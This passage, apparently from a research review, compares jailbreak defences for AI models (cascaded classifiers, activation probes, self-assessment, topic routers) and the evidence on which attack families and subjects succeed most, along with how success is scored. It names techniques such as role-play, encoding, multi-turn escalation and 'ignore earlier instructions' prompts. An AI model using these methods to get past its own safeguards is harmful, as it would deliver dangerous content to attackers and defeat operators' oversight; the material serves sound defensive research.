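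Running an expensive check only on messages that a cheap one has flagged saves money, but it catches fewer attacks than letting either check block a message. Suppose the cheap check flags 98 per cent of attacks, the expensive one flags 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. If either can block a message, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the expensive check receives only what the cheap one has flagged, the pair catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent, which is less than the expensive check would catch alone. The cheap check therefore needs a low threshold for flagging messages. This is acceptable because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user.

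In the final version, the first check is a probe that reuses calculations the answering model has already made, so it adds almost no computation. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

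| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

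The cost saving is clear, as Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1 per cent of the cost of running the model. The security gain is less certain, because the final design had only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the changes helped. However, the designs protected different Claude models, and the terms of the bounty changed over time.

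Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 figure comes from the 2025 tests. In the newer paper's own comparison, separate classifiers refused 0.073 per cent, so the drop is closer to a third.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more capable group would also fail. When Anthropic announced the final design, it reported no universal jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted in June that the company was still reporting none for its Claude Mythos model, although a narrower jailbreak had drawn a response from the US government.

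A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate on particular subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict filters, the question "What is protein?" switched a journalist to a weaker model. The same question later got a normal answer.

These layers help only when they are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the filters' coverage of exchanges with contractors. In the 2025 bounty, an error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Operators therefore need to test the whole system as well as its parts.

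### Checks that use the model's internal activity

The probe in Anthropic's final design is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from an external classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, its scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well.

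Other researchers have tried to disrupt jailbreaks inside the model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the internal activity that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced in eight open models, and trained simple classifiers to tell them apart. They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed and had it skip the layers of its network where the signs of a jailbreak were strongest. The model gave no harmful answer to 78 of 100 jailbreaks and still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly.

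Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that such prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of the effect remains even when layers are skipped. They counted garbled output as a successful defence and give no success rate for the same 100 jailbreaks without the intervention, so its true effect may be smaller than 78 per cent. Their test prompts also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and a new style of attack might produce a weaker signal.

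Changing the model's internal activity can also make it less useful. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, adjusted selected features of that activity in four open models. They chose the features using attacks that wrap a request in extra text, but the method also worked on attacks that reword the request. As protection increased, the models became steadily worse at following ordinary instructions, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A retrieval-augmented assistant relies on instructions to keep to its documents, so its operator would need to measure the loss in instruction-following in particular.

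These methods require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online service usually lacks this access and depends on the provider to add the methods.

A provider can also ask the model to judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation straight after it answers. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Anthropic began using the method in June 2026 and says it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

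Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any attack that both missed. A prompt that gets the model to answer may also get it to rate the conversation as safe. The assessment comes after the answer, so it is better suited to finding misuse than to preventing an individual harmful reply.

### A defence that may have helped the attack

A check might help an attack succeed if it rewrites messages, but not if it only blocks them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven small open models but tested defences on only two. They used ten disguised prompts and ten role-play prompts. The table shows how many of the 20 attacks succeeded.

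| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| List of suspicious phrases | 7 | 5 |
| Standing reminder to refuse harmful requests | 2 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt first | 12 | 1 |
| Filter for unusual characters and encodings | 10 | 9 |

Paraphrasing a request might remove its disguise, but it might also remove the cues that would have made the model refuse. Niloy and Rahaman suggest that the loss of cues could explain Mistral's result, but they didn't test this. The rise from 10 to 12 could easily be chance, since they ran each prompt only once.

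The improvement for Llama is uncertain too. The judge was a simple program that counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase, and it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the main experiment, that error accounted for at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 apparent successes, so some of the nine attacks in the table may have failed even without a defence. The reminder looks promising for both models, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless questions it made the models refuse.

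### Limits that don't depend on recognising an attack

All these filters let a message through unless they detect something suspicious. An assistant with a narrow purpose can instead answer only questions that match a list of allowed subjects and send a fixed reply to everything else, such as "I can only answer questions about benefits."

In the earlier example, both filters passed the 200 encoded attempts because they couldn't understand them and so found no harm in them. A router that had to match each question to a subject would find no match for these attempts and would send the fixed reply, as it would to most requests for stories. The answering model would never receive either kind of message, so it couldn't decode them or take on a role.

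The disadvantage is that ordinary questions can fail to match too. If a router failed to place 2 per cent of 100,000 legitimate questions a day, 2,000 would get an unhelpful reply. This would probably happen more often to people who write in slang or a second language than to fluent writers. Inviting users to rephrase would reduce the harm.

A router is still a classifier, so attackers can look for its mistakes. They can also ask about a permitted subject for a bad purpose. No published tests seem to compare fixed replies with jailbreak filters on the same attacks. An operator could run such a test by sending each attack to the router alone, the filters alone and both together.

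The source labels in the June 2026 framework work similarly, because the model can rank text by where it came from without deciding whether it is an attack. The layer containing the labels had by far the lowest false positive rate of the three, at 1.3 per cent. But part of that layer's effect came from the scan for known attack phrases, and the labels work only if the model follows them. The experiments on role tags by Ye and colleagues suggest that a text's style can affect the model more than its label does.

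The strongest safeguard is to keep information away from the assistant. If the door's colour appears in neither the operator's instructions nor the document collection, a jailbroken assistant can only guess it. This protects a company's secrets, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak from extracting dangerous knowledge that the model learned in training, which the operator can't remove.

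## Which attacks and which subjects get through most often

A fair comparison of attacks needs the same requests, model and judge. Studies that test several types of attack at once come closest. In several of them, role-play succeeds more often than encoding, but the order changes with the model, and few measure how often the same requests succeed without any disguise. None includes policy puppetry by name, so the nearest substitute is a prompt that claims to override the model's instructions.

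### Two studies that put role-play first

In *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine*, Pathade (2025) collected more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from public repositories, online forums and earlier research, and tested them on GPT-4, Claude 2 and two small open models. Role-play succeeded in 89.6 per cent of attempts, logic traps such as moral dilemmas in 81.4 per cent, encoding in 76.2 per cent and multi-turn dialogue in 68.7 per cent.

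These figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The two commercial models date from July 2023 and March 2024. Many of the prompts came from places where people share jailbreaks that have already worked, which probably raised all the rates. Pathade scored the answers by combining keyword matching, a GPT-based judge and a measure of how much each answer differed from a standard refusal, but doesn't explain what happened when these disagreed. Pathade also gives no counts for each family and no results for undisguised requests.

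*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, aimed at 68 forbidden goals. The three researchers work for Dreadnode, which makes software for attacking AI systems, and they used its software to run the attacks. In each attack, another language model wrote the prompts and revised them after seeing Llama Scout's replies. Some attacks also added a fixed disguise, such as role-play or Base64 encoding. Attacks with role-play succeeded 100 per cent of the time, those with no added disguise 80 per cent and those with Base64 75 per cent.

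By these figures, role-play raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and Base64 lowered it by five. If the 674 attacks were spread evenly over the test's five options, each had about 135, and a five-point difference could easily be chance. The attacking model had already reworded the requests behind the 80 per cent figure, so a question about the door's colour might have reached Llama Scout as a query from a worried locksmith. The comparison therefore shows how much a disguise adds to an automated attack, which may differ from how much it adds to a plain question.

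The scoring is also generous. Dheekonda and colleagues report an overall success rate of 85 per cent, or 573 "findings" in 674 attacks. But they class only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. Without those 152, the rate is 62 per cent. The rates for the separate disguises may also include refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

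### Subtracting the rate for plain requests

Suppose the door assistant names the colour in reply to 30 of 100 plain questions, and to 35 of 100 questions placed inside a story. The story raised the success rate by only five percentage points. An operator who attributed all 35 successes to the story might buy a filter that detects stories, when the main problem is that the assistant often breaks its rule even when asked plainly.

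MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much less safely models behave when someone tries to jailbreak them. For text models, it first measures safety without an attack, using 1,200 ordinary prompts in 12 risk categories. It then applies widely known jailbreaks, uses the same evaluators, and reports the difference between the two results as the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack.

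Niloy and Rahaman tested plain requests as well as attacks on their seven small open models, with 50 prompts of each kind per model. The table gives the share of answers that their main judge, a language model, rated fully or partly harmful.

| Kind of prompt | Harmful answers | Difference from plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.7% | – |
| Claim to override the model's instructions | 8.0% | +0.3 points |
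| Unrestricted persona | 14.0% | +6.3 points |
| Hypothetical, fictional or educational setting | 53.4% | +45.7 points |
| Encoded, misspelt or translated text | 62.3% | +54.6 points |

In this study disguised text got through most often, the reverse of the order in the other two. However, the judge rated only 7.1 per cent of the answers to disguised text fully harmful, or about 25 out of 350. The other four kinds of prompt together produced about 20 such answers out of 1,400, so disguised text still ranks first on this stricter measure, but at a much lower rate.

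Phi-4, one of the seven models under attack, also judged the answers, using only the first 500 characters of each. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 had. Niloy and Rahaman don't say whether the five kinds of prompt contained the same 50 requests, so the differences in the table are approximate.

Mistral 7B accounts for most of the baseline rate of harmful answers. It gave harmful answers to 46 per cent of plain requests, compared with an average of just over 1 per cent for the other six models. Adding a persona raised Mistral's rate by 16 percentage points, while claiming to override the instructions lowered it by ten.

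The role-play results in the table also depend heavily on how role-play is defined. Personas added little to attack success and fictional settings may have added a lot, which is consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on both. Pathade counted hypothetical scenarios as role-play, so part of role-play's lead in that study may come from prompts that Niloy and Rahaman put in a different group.

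Encoding succeeded least often in the student attacks on Minerva, the small Italian model. Giarrusso and colleagues report a success rate of 9.4 per cent, possibly because the model couldn't decode many of the messages. The number of attempts also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of DeepInception, which uses nested stories, and a rewriting attack.

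### Fixed disguises and attacks that adapt

Many familiar ways of disguising a harmful request no longer work on stronger models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 7,826 harmful requests to three of Anthropic's models. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

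Some attacks put the request into a fixed template, such as Base64, a cipher or an unrestricted persona. Others had a language model reword the request once to make it more persuasive, sometimes by adding a role or a hypothetical scene. TAP, a search method, generated several versions and used the replies to develop the most promising ones.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
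|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search with revisions (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The comparison slightly favours the search, because each search had several tries at the same request, while each template counted as a separate attempt. But even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 involved different requests, the templates together would have got harmful answers to only 1.0 per cent of requests, compared with 8.5 per cent for the search.

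The template figure combines encoding and role-play, so it doesn't show which worked better. Well-known versions of both rarely worked on these two models, but wording tailored to the particular request often still did. Franco gives no rate for plain requests, so the table doesn't show how much the rewording raised the success rate. The attacking model used on Fable 5.1 was also different from the one used on Fable 5, which makes the apparent decline between them less certain.

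Encoding remains important to people who attack systems with filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers to hide both the question and the answer. The examples were selected for the paper, so 19 out of 28 isn't a success rate. Still, it suggests why testing a model without its filters can underrate encoding. A cipher can hide the request from the filter while another technique in the same prompt overcomes the model's refusal.

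### Political content and malicious code

In Pathade's tests, political prompts succeeded in 85.5 per cent of attempts, legal ones in 79.4 per cent, sexually explicit ones in 76.1 per cent and requests for malicious code in 58.3 per cent. Techniques also varied by subject. The legal prompts often used courtroom hypotheticals and the explicit ones erotic role-play, while attackers seeking malicious code disguised the text or claimed an educational purpose. The 27-point gap between political prompts and requests for malicious code could therefore come from the subject, the technique or both.

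Franco used the same attacks on every subject, which makes the comparison fairer. The next table covers five of the ten subject categories and combines the results of the single rewording and the search. Some rates were calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
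| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Both Fable models were more vulnerable on politics than on cybersecurity, which matches Pathade's order, but Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on cybersecurity. All three resisted privacy attacks well, but *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that attacks on MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, succeeded for 70 per cent of privacy requests and only 10 per cent of those about violence. An operator therefore can't apply one model's list of risky subjects to another.

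Broad categories can also hide a particular weakness. In Franco's category for advice and decisions, Fable 5.1 failed on 9.5 per cent of attempts overall, but on 45.6 per cent of those about psychological manipulation.

### Why some subjects may be easier

One possible reason is that the rules for some subjects are vague. A working computer virus is easier to recognise than the point where campaign advice becomes manipulation, both for the model and for the judge scoring its answers. Dheekonda and colleagues' judge gave the maximum score to both a job description with gendered wording and a complete ransomware program. A high rate on a vague subject may therefore reflect a strict judge as well as a weak model. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could start by checking whether human judges disagree more about the subjects with the highest rates.

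There is better evidence that companies hold back from blocking a subject because it has lawful uses. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, reports that OpenAI executives were reluctant to make models refuse many biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hindered American government researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.

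Computer security involves the same conflict. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the security company LayerX found Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it, and closing it could also stop companies from testing their own networks. These cases show that lawful uses affect how strictly companies restrict a subject, but they don't show how much of the difference in success rates is due to those uses.

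Uneven training is well documented for some filters. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers covered only weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, so they could not be expected to catch political manipulation. For the models, the evidence is indirect. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the search became less successful on child safety, falling from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent, while the single persuasive rewording became more successful on crime and economic harm, rising from 0.5 to 15.7 per cent. Extra training on child safety could explain the fall, but Franco had no access to the training records. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* also suggests that subject-specific training may explain MiniMax M2's results, but does not test this.

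### Seventeen consumer apps in November 2024

Most of these researchers tested models alone, but Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested finished products, which may have had filters of their own. Its report, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, describes attacks on 17 popular apps as they stood on 10 November 2024. The team ran the tests by hand and read the answers to decide which attacks had worked. The results are now out of date because companies have since replaced many of the models and filters.

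The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | Attacks in one message | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Content that breaks safety rules (five subjects) | 20.7–28.3% | 39.5–54.6% |
| The app's standing instructions | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Text from the model's training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | 0% | 0% |

The apps were therefore much better at resisting data leaks than at refusing harmful requests. The rates in the first row would mislead a company worried about its assistant's confidential instructions. Leak rates were low on average, but the most effective method, telling the app to ignore its earlier instructions, exposed its standing instructions in 9.9 per cent of attempts.

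Multi-turn attacks have less of an advantage than they appear to have in the table, because the single-message figures are averages of six methods, including one that asks the model to repeat a word thousands of times and never produced harmful content. Storytelling succeeded in 52.1 to 73.9 per cent of attempts and role-play in 48.5 to 69.9 per cent, while the two multi-turn methods averaged 43.2 and 45.9 per cent on the safety goals. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 acknowledges choosing the two multi-turn methods because they had seemed the most effective.

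The old DAN persona ("do anything now") succeeded in at most 9.2 per cent of attempts, which again suggests that results for a famous persona are a poor guide to how well role-play works in general. Malicious code was the easiest of the safety subjects to obtain, although it had been the hardest of Pathade's four subjects.

The team used only five prompts for each method and repeated each one five times, so a few unusually good or bad prompts could have changed the results. They didn't measure how often the apps answered plain requests. They also didn't name the apps or say which ones had separate filters.

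### Cisco's multi-turn tests

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article also gave success rates of 8 to 88 per cent, but these are a separate finding. The five-turn result came from the Wall Street Journal. It shows that such attacks can work but not how often, because the published accounts give no number of attempts and don't make clear which filters were active.

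For *Proprietary Problems*, a report Cisco published on 27 May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent 30,090 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to each answer. Success rates ranged from 2 to 65 per cent for single prompts and from 8 to 88 per cent for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang state that their results don't describe products with content filters.

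Single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 2.7 per cent of the time, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) attributes results like this to safety training, most of which uses short exchanges with a single question. But Amazon's Nova Lite was more vulnerable to single prompts, which succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time, than to multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time. Conley and Chang don't report using the same requests in both tests, so differences in the requests may account for part of either change.

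Of five multi-turn strategies, role-play had the highest success rate, at 29.9 per cent, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions, had the lowest, at 20.0 per cent. Rates varied far more between models. For every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Rates also differed between settings of the same model. The multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.3 per cent with reasoning off and 43.5 per cent with it on.

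Among single prompts, hate speech got through most often, at 27.5 per cent, followed by profanity and specialised advice. In the multi-turn tests, requests about murder succeeded 61 per cent of the time and bomb threats 4 per cent, although both concern violence. The murder and bomb-threat rates are rough because they come from 75 and 54 attacks, spread over 15 models. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly because the prompts were known to work. For the success labels, they relied on existing ones from Cisco, which sells security products, as does Palo Alto Networks, and did not recheck them.

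### Models, products and assistants with retrieval

The May 2025 and May 2026 comparisons, Niloy and Rahaman's attack tests and the Cisco report all tested models without a product's filters. Pathade retested some successful prompts with filters on the output but does not report the results. Franco's study also aims to measure models alone, but Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44 per cent of the matched attempts. Franco treats these as the model declining to answer, though a filter run by the provider could have produced some of them.

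The tests of the 17 consumer apps are the main evidence about finished products. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, comes close to testing products in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well the safeguards of four leading models resist requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between the models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000. The ranking doesn't compare families of attack.

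None of these comparisons tested an assistant known to answer from retrieved passages. The June 2026 test of a three-layer defence did use such an assistant, but it covered only role hijacking among the three attack families. GDS's count for GOV.UK Chat doesn't separate attacks by type, and An and colleagues compared subjects using plain questions. No published test seems to cover role-play, policy puppetry and encoding on the same retrieval-augmented assistant.

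## How tests are scored and what they leave out

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges the answers, how many tries each request gets and which attacks the testers include. Changing any of these can make the same assistant look much safer or much weaker.

### Refusal phrases, model judges and human reviewers

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help", and to count the attack as successful if none appear. This method is fast and repeatable, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and misunderstandings as successes.

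One of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back. They tried it on three small open models, with 50 requests each. The search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0 per cent, the highest rate of the eight attacks. A model judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted four, or 2.7 per cent, the lowest rate of the eight. The researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

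A model judge can take meaning into account, but it makes its own mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general models with short instructions. The paper gives each judge's precision (the share of answers it flagged that people also considered harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers it flagged). The last column of the table shows the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers, calculated from these figures.

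| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, by majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For the classifier this gives 44 per cent, close to the human figure. But precision falls when fewer attacks work. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless answers, so it could report a 16 per cent success rate for an assistant that never gave a harmful answer. Multiplying by the same precision would still leave 13 per cent.

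It is better to use both error rates. If R is the reported rate, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, then

true rate = (R − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, R equals FPR, so the formula correctly gives zero. The formula works only if the judge is as accurate on the new answers as on the ones people labelled, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it is. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open models gave under several attacks. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge should get right.

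The way an answer begins can also change a judge's verdict. When Gao added a polite refusal before harmful answers that the judges had caught, the three general models reversed between 39 and 88 per cent of their verdicts, although the harmful text was still there. The classifier reversed 0.4 per cent. Gao did not test leading closed models or refine the judges' instructions, either of which might reduce these errors.

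Human review is the standard for checking the other methods, but reviewers also need a definition of a successful jailbreak. The reviewers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. Other studies require the answer to be correct and usable. Two reviewers could therefore apply different definitions correctly and disagree about the same answer. Few reviewers have the expertise to tell whether instructions on dangerous subjects would work.

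### Answers that sound harmful but don't help the attacker

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into five kinds. Suppose a door is green and a user tries to make the assistant reveal its colour.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Refused | "I can't discuss that." |
| Irrelevant | "The garage is white." |
| Unhelpful | "It's a colour you'd notice from the street." |
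| Incorrect | "The door is red." |
| Successful | "The door is green." |

Liu and colleagues count only the last as a success. Under the looser definition in *Jailbroken*, the wrong colour would count too.

An answer can sound alarming without addressing the request. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model asked about physical assault wrote about attacks on the internet instead. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count this as a successful jailbreak.

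To keep the judge focused on the request, the researchers give it a reference with keywords for the subject and a list of what a complete answer would include. The judge then checks whether the answer refuses, stays on the subject, gives enough detail and is correct. The researchers tested this method with 200 harmful requests, five attacks and four models, and had five graduate students review the results. The table shows the success rates for three of the attacks against GPT-4o mini.

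| Scored by | DeepInception | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 38.5% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 17.0% | 77.0% | 43.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 42.0% | 6.5% |
| Judge with a reference | 7.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Human reviewers | 9.5% | 22.5% | 5.0% |

Across all attacks and models, the attack success rates based on GPT-4's scoring were on average 27 percentage points higher than those based on the reviewers' scoring. That average is approximate because several figures for the PAIR attack are identical for two models, which suggests a copying error.

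Xin and colleagues also used GPT-4 as their judge when they reported that ReNeLLM succeeded against GPT-4o 76 per cent of the time and CodeChameleon 71 per cent. Their model and judging instructions were different, so those rates can't simply be scaled down. But some of the successes may have been answers an attacker couldn't use. Liu and colleagues found that ReNeLLM's rewording sometimes changed the request, for example from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft.

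Writing a reference for a dangerous subject means collecting the information the assistant is supposed to withhold. This is easier for an operator with a narrow rule, as in the door example, where the reference is one word.

StrongREJECT, one of the judges in the table, was an earlier attempt to exclude useless answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the judge decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

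(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0. The hint about a colour you'd notice from the street might get 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, for a score of 0.375. "The door is green" could score 1, but so could "The door is red", because the rubric doesn't include the correct answer.

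### How much worse jailbroken answers are

A model may also answer less accurately under a jailbreak than it normally would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without grading dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to overcome the refusals, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

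(B − J) ÷ B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the tax is 50 per cent.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, reached 92 per cent in mathematics, though some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of this loss. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, two attacks that rewrite the prompt got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

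This loss isn't reliable protection for operators, because it is much smaller in some newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on science questions by 33.1 per cent on average, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7 per cent when it was set to think for as long as possible. Nikolić and colleagues had not found smaller losses in larger Llama 3.1 models. The newer tests used the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, which probably reduced the measured loss, but a determined attacker would do the same.

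Jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. A jailbreak that ruins a model's ability to do mathematics could still get it to reveal a simple secret, such as the colour of a door, because that takes almost no reasoning.

### How repeated attempts change the result

Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

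1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴷ

If a jailbreak has a 5 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is about 40 per cent. One tester could therefore report a success rate of 5 per cent and another 40 per cent for the same assistant, depending on whether they score single attempts or sets of ten.

The formula applies to a single request, not to an average over different requests. If five requests in 100 always work and the other 95 never do, the average success rate is also 5 per cent, but repeating every request ten times doesn't make any more of them succeed. Test results therefore need to include both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that succeed at least once.

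Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. In their main test, with one answer per request, no method had counted a success. With 100 answers, the model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal human review put the figure at about 42 per cent. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse a request.

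Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, it will report a successful attack for about 39 per cent of requests after 50 tries each, even if the assistant never gives a harmful answer. Attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the one with the highest score are especially prone to this error. A person should check those top-scoring answers before they are counted as successes.

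A small test can also miss a serious weakness. If none of 50 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through. It takes 299 attempts without a success to lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. Fifty rewordings of one trick aren't 50 independent attempts, so they provide even less evidence about other attacks.

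### Public prompts and new ones

A filter may do well on a public collection of prompts because its developers trained it on those prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. It reports that the filters detected 54 to 91 per cent of the public prompts but only 3 to 50 per cent of the new ones.

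These figures count harmless prompts that a filter correctly passed as well as attacks it detected, so they aren't detection rates in the usual sense. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that passed everything would score 38 per cent on the public prompts and 7 per cent on the new ones without detecting any attacks.

Young also gives each filter's overall results on harmful and harmless prompts, so readers can estimate how many harmful prompts the filter caught in each group. The estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't say how many of the ten new harmless prompts each filter let through.

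| Filter | Reported score, public | Reported score, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
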